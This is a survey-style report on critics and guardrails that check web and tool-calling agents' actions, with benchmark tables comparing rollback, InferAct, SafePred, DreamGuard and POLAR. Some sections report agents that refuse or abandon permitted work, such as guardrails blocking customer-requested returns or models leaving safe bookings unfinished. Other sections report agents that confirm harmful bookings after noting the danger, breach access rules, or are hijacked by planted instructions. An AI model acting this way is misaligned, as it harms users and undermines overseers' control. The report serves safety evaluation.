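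The critique module judges the action only after the browser has executed it, so it is not a critic in the sense used so far. It can't prevent a bad click, but it can limit the consequences.

Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with two others on live websites. One only moves forward, apart from an ordinary Back action, and the other uses best-first search like that of Koh and colleagues. GPT-4o graded the runs. The table gives the share of tasks completed in full.

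| Model and tasks | Forward only | Best-first search | Explicit rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100 random tasks | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

Explicit rollback did best in every row. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but rollback also did better in four smaller comparisons with fine-tuned models. Best-first search changed pages more often, about 7 times per task with GPT-4o compared with 3.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page halfway to the goal may show no sign of progress, so it gets a low score and the search abandons it too early.

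### Dead ends that the agent notices too late

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an agent got stuck and had to recover, for example by starting again or pressing Back several times. This happened in 19% of cases with the forward-only agent and 7% with explicit rollback. These figures are the most direct evidence here on dead ends, but they mostly cover milder problems, since a state is not strictly a dead end if the agent can leave it and still finish the task.

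The agent also has to enter a bad state before it can recognise that the state is bad. If it opens a one-time sign-in link and then loses the page, rollback can return it to the link's URL but can't make the link work again. WebOperator has a similar weakness. Dihan and colleagues report that its destructive actions sometimes eliminated a state the agent needed for the correct solution, and that its safeguards could not prevent all such dead ends.

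An agent may not notice a mistake until several steps after making it. In one of WebOperator's failures, the agent filled in the URL field of a forum post, then the title and text, and pressed submit. The site returned a general server error. Nothing on the page showed that the URL field had caused it, so the agent repeated the same steps until it failed.

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *BEAP-Agent*, found the same delay on desktop tasks. When their agent noticed an error, an earlier step than the most recent one had often caused it, so they let the agent go back several steps. It tried this in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of the attempts succeeded (more than 80% in the Chrome browser). But removing backtracking lowered task success only from 28.2% to 26.3%, about 7 of 369 tasks.

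### Getting back is a skill of its own

An agent may also wrongly believe that it has returned to an earlier state. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Recovery*, mostly on desktop tasks. They stopped a successful run partway through and had the agent make deliberate wrong moves. After the agent tried to recover, they compared the screen with the original and replayed the remaining steps of the successful run. If the replay failed, the agent had not restored the earlier state, even if the screen looked right. A changed settings file, for example, might not appear on the screen.

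The agents rarely recovered on their own. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, recovered in less than 1% of cases. When the researchers told the agents to return to a particular earlier state, recovery rates rose by an average of about 18 percentage points.

On complete tasks, adding a recovery step helped some models and may have hurt others. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.4% to 44.3% in the best of four versions. EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, but that drop is within the variation between runs. In one failure, the agent continued as if a font menu were open, although a terminal window covered it.

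Agents don't always repair the errors they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents that were not web agents. The agents detected an error in about a third of the runs but never removed the faulty state. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often detection prevents failure.

Saved snapshots can make recovery more exact. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes test environments that save the browser's memory and files together, so an agent can return to the middle of a page visit. The paper does not guarantee that a restored session will continue identically when outside services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) also covers changes on remote services, such as a database update. But restoring a shop's database would not bring back a parcel that a courier had already collected.

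### Four mistakes compared

If the agent opens the page of a steel lamp instead of a brass one, it can go back. Checking every link in advance would probably take more work than occasionally going back from a wrong page. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking afterwards is enough for many such mistakes, provided the agent notices them soon.

Returning to a URL may restore a page without the text entered in its form. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a test page by its URL, all three browsers lost text that the page had not saved. If the page had saved only the first edit, that older version came back, and an agent could easily mistake it for the finished text. WebOperator can retype what it entered itself, but not a paragraph that the user wrote before handing over the task. A critic could warn the agent about unsaved text before it leaves the page.

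If the shop session expires, the agent may find a sign-in form at every earlier URL. WebOperator's comparison of pages would probably detect this, but the agent can continue only if it can sign in again, which may require a code from the user's phone. A critic can flag a click on "Log out" more easily than it can predict when a session will time out. None of these experiments reports separate results for expired sessions.

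Backtracking can't recall a sent message, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and emails need special handling, including more caution before the agent commits. *ACRFence* (2026) found that restoring a tool-calling agent to an earlier checkpoint could also lead it to repeat an irreversible action. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restored agent may send a payment twice unless it keeps a record of its past actions.

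The agent therefore has to catch a mistaken message before sending it. WebOperator might postpone the message, which helps if the agent discovers in the meantime that it has the wrong recipient. Otherwise, the agent sends the same message a few steps later.

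## Safety experiments with critics that can block actions

Researchers can test a critic that blocks actions by running the agent with and without it and counting wrong purchases, broken rules or leaked files, as well as finished tasks. Most such experiments use agents that operate desktop programs or call software functions, but two of the main designs, InferAct and SafePred, also have results from shopping or other websites.

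### Asking before "Buy Now"

InferAct, the critic by Fang and colleagues described earlier, alerts the user if the task the agent appears to be doing doesn't match the request. The researchers chose by hand which actions it checks, and some can occur mid-task. If the user wants a heated apple in the fridge, heating the apple doesn't complete the task, so another model call checks whether the agent is making correct progress.

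In the latest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on three tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo as the actor. In WebShop, the simulated shop, the critical action is clicking "Buy Now". In HotPotQA, the agent searches Wikipedia to answer a question, and the critical action is giving the answer. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, the critical actions are cleaning, heating, cooling and declaring the task finished.

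InferAct had a higher Macro-F1 than every simpler method in eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three critic models. Macro-F1 averages how well a critic handles wrong and correct runs. The table shows the counts, calculated from the published results, behind this score for one version of InferAct with Llama-3-70B.

| Test | Wrong runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 149 of 182 (82%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
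| HotPotQA | 24 of 68 (35%) | 30 of 172 (17%) |
| ALFWorld | 14 of 18 (78%) | 7 of 87 (8%) |

When the researchers simply asked Llama whether the agent's steps were correct, it flagged only 8 of the 182 wrong purchases. InferAct flagged 149 but also flagged more than half of the correct purchases.

Fang and colleagues count both misses and false alarms as errors. InferAct made 86 errors on WebShop, and 98 when GPT-4-Turbo was the critic. A rule that asked the user about every purchase would have made 90 errors, all of them false alarms, and would have let no wrong purchase through.

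The simple rule does well here because the actor chose the wrong product in two-thirds of the purchases, so a question was usually justified. A better actor would make constant questions more annoying, but it would also make InferAct's alerts less precise. If 10% of purchases were wrong and the critic's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, about 13% of its alerts would be correct.

The critic's probabilities were also unreliable. This version of InferAct estimates the probability of a mismatch and alerts the user when it exceeds a threshold, which the researchers tuned on 50 examples. For Llama on WebShop, the threshold was 0.98, so the critic apparently raised an alert only when its estimate was close to 1, yet it flagged 59% of correct purchases. Its probabilities were off by about 27 percentage points on average. The pausing rule described earlier would lead to bad decisions with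 such estimates.

Fang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and found no steady improvement with size. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes flagged issues that went beyond the task, such as whether an apple needed slicing before the agent heated it. These count as false alarms in the test, although a real user might welcome some of them.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the alerts help an agent correct itself. GPT-4-Turbo played the user, with access to the right answer, and the agent could retry each task over three rounds. The simulated user could check at most half of the runs in each round, and false alarms counted toward this limit first.

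| How the runs to check were chosen | WebShop success with yes/no feedback | WebShop success with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the critic | 32.3% | 37.3% |
| InferAct | 35.7% | 47.7% |
| The user checks every run | 39.3% | 57.0% |

The agent started at 30.0%. InferAct helped, but much of the benefit depended on a user explaining what was wrong. Real users may give less useful explanations than a model that is given the correct product.

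Each check took about 4 seconds and cost about 1 cent with GPT-4-Turbo. The delay and expense are acceptable before a purchase, but they would add up if the critic checked every click.

### Checking predicted consequences against rules

InferAct infers what the agent is trying to do from its past steps. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts an action's consequences and checks the predicted consequences against written rules. It is a guardrail for agents that operate desktop programs and websites.

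In the main example, an agent has to get a Python project running and does so by changing the computer's main Python version. Other programs that depend on the old version may then stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the system. A critic that evaluates only the next screen would probably approve the change.

Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. For each candidate action, another language model, acting as the world model, receives:

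- the user's task and the agent's current plan
- the current screen as an accessibility tree
- the candidate action and up to seven recent steps
- the list of rules

In a single response, the world model first predicts what will change on the screen. It then predicts the longer-term effect, including whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or makes an irreversible change. It does not simulate a series of future screens, because errors tend to accumulate over several steps. Finally, it lists any rules the action would break and suggests a safer alternative.

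A fixed formula computes a risk score from the rules an action breaks. In the published cases, the threshold for blocking is 0.7, and the blocked actions score 0.8. After a block, the actor receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. The published procedure has no step for when every attempt fails, so a developer would have to decide whether the agent should stop or ask the user.

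Suppose the agent with the lamp order proposes "Cancel order". The world model might predict that the page will show a cancelled order and that no lamp will reach the office. That outcome would break the general rule, and the feedback might suggest "Edit address" instead. Buying a final-sale lamp that the user requested would break no rule. SafePred could allow this irreversible purchase because a prediction of irreversibility affects the verdict only if the action also breaks a rule.

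In one case, an agent was about to run a script that needed the administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would guess by typing the word "password", so SafePred blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to enter the real password. In another case, the agent kept opening the same bookmark menu without making progress. SafePred blocked this under the general rule even though the click was harmless, so some of its blocks save time rather than prevent harm.

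### SafePred results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a desktop benchmark that includes malicious instructions hidden in documents and tasks where the agent may cause harm on its own. They also used WASP, which plants malicious instructions on code-sharing and discussion websites. The percentages for WASP correspond to 84 tests.

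| Protection | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: succeeded | WASP: complied | WASP: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety warning | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On WASP, the agent broke the rules in 38 tests without protection, 9 when the researchers showed it the rules, 6 with HarmonyGuard, and 2 with SafePred. HarmonyGuard checks actions against rules without predicting their future effects, so most of the safety gain did not require prediction. SafePred's larger advantage over these methods was in task success, probably because its feedback helped the agent choose a better action.

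The rules came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they suited the tests well. A real deployment would not have rules written for the exact problems its users will meet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules limit the guardrail even when its predictions are accurate.

A language model judged whether the agent complied with the rules. A language model also judged task completion on OS-Harm, while WASP used fixed rules for this. The OS-Harm results therefore depend entirely on a model's judgment, and the judge may miss the same harms as the guardrail.

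WASP is the more relevant benchmark for web agents, but it tests hostile instructions, not buttons with unclear or permanent effects. OS-Harm has 11 tasks in the Chrome browser, and the agent followed the safety rules in all of them even without protection, so these tasks can't show whether SafePred prevents harm in a browser.

SafePred also needs a strong world model. With weaker models, compliance on OS-Harm was 92% to 94% and success was 19% to 24%, little better than without a guardrail. One of the weaker models was a small model that the researchers trained on predictions for OS-Harm tasks, which should have given it an advantage.

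With Qwen3-Max, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the running time.

### The 44 tasks with delayed harm

Chen and colleagues separately analysed 44 OS-Harm tasks in which harm could appear later, for example because the agent stores a password in plain text or writes insecure code. These tasks test long-term prediction most directly.

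Compliance rose from 93.2% (41 of 44 tasks) to 100%. The tasks form 22 pairs, each with an original and a modified version, so the three extra successes may not be independent. None of the tasks is in the Chrome group.

When given a general safety warning, the agent also followed the rules in all 44 tasks, but it completed only one of them, and an agent that does almost nothing can easily comply.

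The published 35% success rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks appears to be a mistake, because it would mean 15.4 successful tasks. It matches the rate for all 100 tasks, of which SafePred completed 35. Those 35 include 24 of the 56 tasks with short-term risks, which leaves 11 of the 44, or 25%. The unprotected agent completed 10 of the 44.

The same mistake affects the ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of SafePred. They tested the reduced versions on the 44 tasks but listed the results beside the full system's results for all 100. The corrected comparison is below.

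| Version | Complied, of 44 | Succeeded, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| Without feedback on the risk | 44 | 7 |
| Without a revised plan | 41 | 9 |

Long-term prediction therefore accounts for three more compliant tasks and one more success. Chance could easily explain both differences, so the experiment provides little evidence that predicting delayed consequences prevents harm.

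### A running estimate of risk

A language model takes several seconds to predict the consequences of each action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster guardrail for tool-calling agents. The guardrail keeps a compact numerical summary of the run and updates it at every step, instead of writing out a prediction.

A small language model converts the task, the latest observation and the candidate action into lists of numbers. A recurrent neural network combines these with its running summary of the earlier steps and predicts what that summary would be after the action. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for whether the action would cause immediate harm and one for whether the run is heading towards harm.

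To train the second score, the researchers labelled the steps before each harmful action as partly risky. They gave the step just before the harmful action a label of 1, the one before that about 0.5, and the one before that about 0.26. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. The first two steps are harmless by themselves, but together they make the third more suspicious.

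DreamGuard smooths the second score over time and combines it with the first. It blocks an action if the immediate risk is high, and holds it if the combined risk is high. To set the thresholds, the researchers take the highest score from each safe run and choose a value that only a preset share of those scores exceeds.

Lin and colleagues trained the guardrail on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and then tested it on new runs from that benchmark and on three others.

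| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

DreamGuard's checks took 25 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run before every click. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same comparison. But DreamGuard was much less accurate on the three unfamiliar benchmarks, where it missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs.

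The first column also makes the guardrail look somewhat safer than it is, because a run counts as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step, even after the harmful action. Lin and colleagues also report how often it intervened before the first harmful step, which was 96.3% on SafetyDrift but only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. Stopping the harmful step itself would also be soon enough, so for each benchmark, the share of runs in which DreamGuard acted in time lies between this figure and the one in the first column.

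Very early alarms have a disadvantage too. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful one. The user would then see a harmless action with a high risk score and no explanation of what might go wrong, and may well approve it.

### The same guardrails in live runs

Lin and colleagues also connected several guardrails to a GPT-5.1 agent that called simulated tools. They used 100 cases from ASSE-Security, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

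| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely, of 48 | Harmless tasks completed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard did best, but it beat TS-Guard, another trained guardrail, by only three cases. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 20 involved malicious instructions and only 2 involved altered or destroyed data, so the test can't show how well DreamGuard would protect a user's orders or files.

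In this test, the researchers set the thresholds so that about 60% of the safe calibration runs would have caused an alarm, but the agent completed only two fewer harmless tasks than it did without a guardrail. The false alarm rate on one set of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

SafePred did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments, where it raised task success. The agent, the tasks and possibly the world model were different, and the developers of a competing guardrail ran the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to expect SafePred's near-perfect compliance elsewhere. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that enforcing predictions did not consistently improve safety and could reduce task completion.

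The balance between prevented harm and lost work depends on how common unsafe cases are. Nearly half of the cases in this test were unsafe. Suppose instead that only 10 of 1,000 ordinary tasks were unsafe, and that each guardrail affected each kind of task as it did in the test.

| Guardrail | Harms prevented | Harmless tasks lost | Tasks lost per prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | 2.3 | 267 | 116 |
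| DreamGuard | 5.4 | 38 | 7 |

Losing seven tasks to prevent one harm may be reasonable if the harm is a leaked password and the user can finish the tasks by hand, but it would make little sense if the harm is an unwanted item that the user can return for free.

### Refusing actions without a known way back

*POLAR* presents a guardrail that directly judges reversibility for agents that change bookings and orders by calling software functions. The guardrail doesn't use a language model to reach its verdict, so it is not a critic as this report usually uses the term, but the experiment compares it with a language-model critic.

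A person first writes down how each function can be undone. The five possible relations resemble the reversibility classes of Waghmare and Sufi:

1. Another function exactly reverses the action.
2. The action can be reversed while some condition holds.
3. Another function partly compensates for it, at a known loss.
4. The action permanently uses something up.
5. The action affects someone or something outside the system, for example by sending an email.

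The first two relations each receive a score between 0 and 1, equal to the author's confidence in them. The third receives a lower score because of the loss, and the last two receive 0. Before the agent changes anything, the guardrail looks for a sequence of functions that would undo the change and gives the sequence the lowest score of any step in it. If that score is below 0.80, or no such sequence exists, the guardrail blocks the call.

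Suppose a shop can reverse a change for a small fee. The author is 95% confident in the relation and rates the loss at 0.10, so the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 and the agent may proceed. If the same change also emails the customer, the score is 0 and the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail never tests the undo, so the score is not the probability that it will work.

The researchers tested six agents on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, for a total of 18 combinations of agent and domain. They compared POLAR with a critic adapted from InferAct. The critic in the experiment was a later version of the one-word reversibility prompt mentioned earlier. It used two model calls before each change and also read the agent's earlier steps.

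The critic raised the average task reward in 9 of the 18 combinations, and POLAR raised it in 8. The results for a weak and a strong agent are typical.

| Agent | Domain | No guardrail | InferAct-style critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shop | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-8B | Telephone | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.541 |
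| Qwen3.5-27B | Shop | 0.383 | 0.349 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Telephone | 0.327 | 0.273 | 0.267 |

The two strongest agents lost reward in five of their six combinations with either guardrail. A veto does little to help an agent that usually makes the right change, because there are few mistakes to prevent and more correct work that it could block.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one ablation, the guardrail allowed only actions that had exact inverses. No airline action has one, so the guardrail refused nearly every change, yet it improved Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087. The full version improved it by 0.080 in a comparable test. A weak agent may do better when it changes less, especially if the correct response to some requests is to leave the booking alone.

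In the shop, POLAR often refused calls to return or exchange delivered items because those actions affect the outside world. It also refused calls to cancel orders. Customers ask for all three actions, but the verdict doesn't depend on whether the customer asked. The guardrail refused 1,745 calls in total, but nobody labelled which of them would have caused harm. The reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, not how much harm either guardrail prevented.

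POLAR also has a mode that asks the customer to confirm an action it can't undo, but the surviving records were too incomplete for the researchers to report its effect.

The method would be harder to apply in a browser, where the agent clicks buttons instead of calling named functions. Someone would have to write undo relations for the buttons on every site and revise them whenever a site changed its returns policy.

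### What happens after a block

A guardrail can catch a harmful action without helping the agent finish the task safely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested this on 45 desktop tasks with a hidden danger, such as a file the agent might overwrite. Every task had a safe solution. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail that was most accurate in their test of single actions, it still completed 28 safely, and 15 unsafely. The guardrail apparently stopped two harmful runs but did not lead the agent to a safe completion in either.

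That can still be a good result, because a user can repeat an unfinished task but may not be able to recover an overwritten file. The result is worse when the agent also abandons harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for a coding agent. Reviewers compared the agent's runs with and without the guardrail. It made 129 runs safer, and in 100 of these the agent still completed all the harmless work. In all, the agent left some harmless work unfinished in 55 runs, and the guardrail had not made 26 of those any safer. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up after the guardrail blocked an action instead of continuing with the parts it could do safely.

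The message that follows a block may therefore matter as much as the decision to block. POLAR replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal, while SafePred explains the risk and suggests an alternative. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's feedback, the agent still complied in all 44 long-term tasks but completed 7 instead of 11. The difference is small, but it fits InferAct's results, where explanations helped the agent much more than a simple yes or no. If a guardrail blocks "Cancel order" without a reason, the agent may abandon the request or try "Reorder" next. Explaining that the user still wants the lamp gives the agent a better chance of finding "Edit address".

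## Experiments that trace why critics fail

When a critic doesn't help, comparing whole runs seldom shows why. The critic may have predicted the wrong outcome, the agent may have ignored a correct warning, or the page may have lacked the information needed to judge the action. Several groups studied these causes separately in 2026. Many used tool-calling agents, games or simulated households, so their figures may not apply to web agents.

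### Optional advice and enforced checks

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents in three set-ups. In the first, the agent worked without forecasts. In the second, it could consult a world model about a candidate action and was free to ignore the forecast. The third, enforced checking, follows SafePred. A guardrail sent candidate actions to the world model and blocked those that looked too risky, and the agent had to revise and resubmit blocked actions. The same language model normally served as both actor and world model.

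One set of tasks consisted of digital workflows for tool-calling agents. The safety adherence score ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent uses tools, data or information outside its permissions. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Model | Adherence: no forecasts | Optional | Enforced | Completion: no forecasts | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
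| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced checking raised adherence for all four models, by about 3 to 10 points, but completion fell by 8 points for GLM and nearly 5 for Terra. Optional advice lowered adherence for two of the models. When Qwen received optional advice from Gemini or DeepSeek instead of itself, its adherence fell by 5 to 6 points.

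The other tasks took place in a simulated household, where an agent might have to clean a fan without getting an electric shock. Enforced checking clearly helped only Gemini on these tasks. The share of its runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20% to 33%, while GLM's fell from 28% to 21%. Terra's result depends on how one counts runs with inconclusive safety checks. Its rate of safe success fell from 27.5% to 26.0% if those runs count as failures, but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% if they are left out. The share of Terra's attempted actions that failed also rose, from 6.1% to 12.7%.

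Some of these differences are probably noise. Terra never consulted the optional world model in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the world model was available. The forecasts can't explain that drop, although having the tool available may have changed the agent's behavior.

Averaged over the models, enforced checking used about 850,000 tokens per workflow task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without checking. In the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many tokens as no checking.

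### Accurate forecasts that miss the danger

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using recorded runs. A model read the history and the candidate action, then predicted whether that action would break a safety rule, or whether a particular later action in the run would. In the workflows, the later action was at most five actions after the current one.

For later actions, accuracy often stayed fairly high while recall dropped sharply. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions break a rule. A model that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 6 harmless actions is 92% accurate. If it catches only 2 and wrongly flags 2, it is still 90% accurate, but its recall falls from 80% to 20%. Some models with lower accuracy had steadier recall, so a developer who chose a world model by accuracy could pick one that misses more risks.

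The test's design partly explains the drop. To forecast the fourth action from now, the model has to predict what the agent will do in between, and the answer key records only what the agent did in that one run. The test also measures whether a model can predict later rule-breaking, which is different from predicting the delayed effects of the current click. A critic that checks every action just before it happens depends mostly on the short forecasts, which were better.

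A forecast can also describe the next page well but leave out the reason not to click. In an example from *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), the world model correctly predicts that a software update will install but omits that nobody has verified its source. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 web forecasts from ten open models plausible, but plausibility did not guarantee a right decision.

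Each model in that test had to choose between executing the action, asking the user and blocking it. One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, executed only 0.08% of the unsafe actions and blocked 99.9% of the actions it should have blocked. However, it never asked the user when it should have. Such a model would look very safe in a test that counted only harmful clicks, but on a shopping site it might refuse a purchase that the user would readily have confirmed. When Hu and colleagues trained models to keep security evidence in their forecasts, the models could keep much more of it and still get worse at deciding when to ask and when to block.

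### Blocking with meaningless explanations

To test whether forecasts make agents safer, Zhao and colleagues spoiled the forecasts while keeping checking enforced. In one version, they replaced the world model's explanation with an unrelated remark, such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." Compared with normal feedback, Qwen's adherence rose by 3.5 points to 88.6, while its completion fell by 10.5 points to 71.9.

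The forecasts may still have been useful. The researchers changed what the agent read but kept the world model's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block actions it classified as dangerous. The result suggests that a block can protect the user even if the agent learns nothing from it. The agent then has more trouble finding another way to finish, much as SafePred's agent completed fewer tasks without feedback. Gemini was an exception, since unrelated explanations lowered both of its scores.

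In another version, the researchers reversed the verdicts, so the guardrail allowed actions the world model had classified as risky and blocked those it had classified as safe. The table lists adherence first, then completion. Its last row shows a separate test in which the researchers tried each action in advance.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
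| Normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Action tried in a sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Every model had better adherence with the deliberately wrong critic than with the normal one. Most ordinary actions are safe, so the wrong critic presumably blocked most of what the agents tried, which left them few chances to break a rule.

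The experiment did not include a guardrail that blocked the same number of actions at random, so it is hard to tell how much of Qwen's 8-point gain from normal checking came from good forecasts and how much came from making the agent reconsider. Random blocks would have stopped more useful work, though, and Qwen's completion fell by only about 1 point, so the guardrail probably did not block at random.

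### When the forecast is correct

In the sandbox test, the researchers ran each candidate action in a separate copy of the agent's environment and checked the result against the safety rules. The guardrail then used the actual result instead of a prediction.

Gemini's adherence was 10 points higher than with normal forecasts. Qwen and GLM did not improve, so wrong forecasts of the next step were apparently not their main problem. The sandbox covers only one action at a time, and only the harms its checks can detect, so an agent can still break a rule several steps later.

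In one of the recorded household runs, which used ordinary forecasts, a correct warning failed to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not support switching off that object. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task. A guardrail that stored its reason for blocking the first attempt could have withheld approval until the hazard was gone.

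### Forecasts that agents skip or misuse

When the advice was optional, the agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of workflow runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was 0% to 20%, depending on the model.

Agents sometimes treated the world model's forecast as permission to act. In one workflow, an agent had prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model because filing the report was irreversible. The model predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. False reassurance may be worse than no forecast, because it can lead the agent to stop checking for itself. In a similar case, however, the agent published a document after a forecast of zero risk, and the benchmark recorded no violation.

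In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed forecasting errors from one group of tasks by letting nine models try actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The models played simple games, moved through simulated rooms and controlled a robot arm. With access to the copy, the average success rate still fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by only 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick, whose success rate fell by 8 points, used it in nearly all of them.

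Forcing the models to simulate before acting lowered the average further. Runs with more simulations also succeeded less often, although this may be partly because agents simulate more when they are already stuck. A common failure was to keep replanning without making progress.

Qian and colleagues tested models on a separate set of questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. The models often used the generator to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a convincing picture of the wrong answer. The researchers recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, which is roughly what WebDreamer does with candidate clicks. A critic that judges only one candidate at a time lacks this protection.

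More detailed warnings don't always help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) replaced a critic's generic warning with an explanation written for the situation. One model improved slightly but still scored no higher than it had with no critic, and another did substantially worse. An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also derail one that was going well. Suppose a critic flags 100 runs, 60 of which would have failed. If its warnings rescue 20% of those 60 and derail 30% of the other 40, the 12 successes gained are cancelled out by 12 lost.

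### Agents that notice the harm and continue

An agent can also ignore a warning it wrote itself. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on booking tasks in which no single page looked dangerous. For example, a colleague emails to request a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Her client record, on a different page, shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

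Most of the agents completed at least 92% of the matching safe bookings. When the booking was harmful, general-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi confirmed it in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. Adding one sentence stating the danger to the user's instruction lowered this rate to between 1% and 22%.

The agents had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. Those that reasoned before acting often wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. This happened in more than 80% of the harmful runs of one DeepSeek model. The same warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than when it appeared on the screen. How a system delivers a critic's warning may therefore matter, though Zhou and colleagues did not test warnings from a critic.

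The Claude and GPT models confirmed at most 3.6% of the harmful bookings, but three of the five versions tested left at least a third of the safe bookings unfinished. Only GPT-6.1-sol at low effort was both careful and useful, completing 84% of the safe bookings.

These results also support using a separate critic, since the models usually recognised the harm when asked directly whether it was safe to proceed. But the critic has to see the right pages, and it would miss the danger if it read only the page with the "Confirm" button. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distinguished harmful bookings from safe ones very well when it had all the pages, but on average not at all when it had only the client record or only the session's page.

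### Searches that hide a second match

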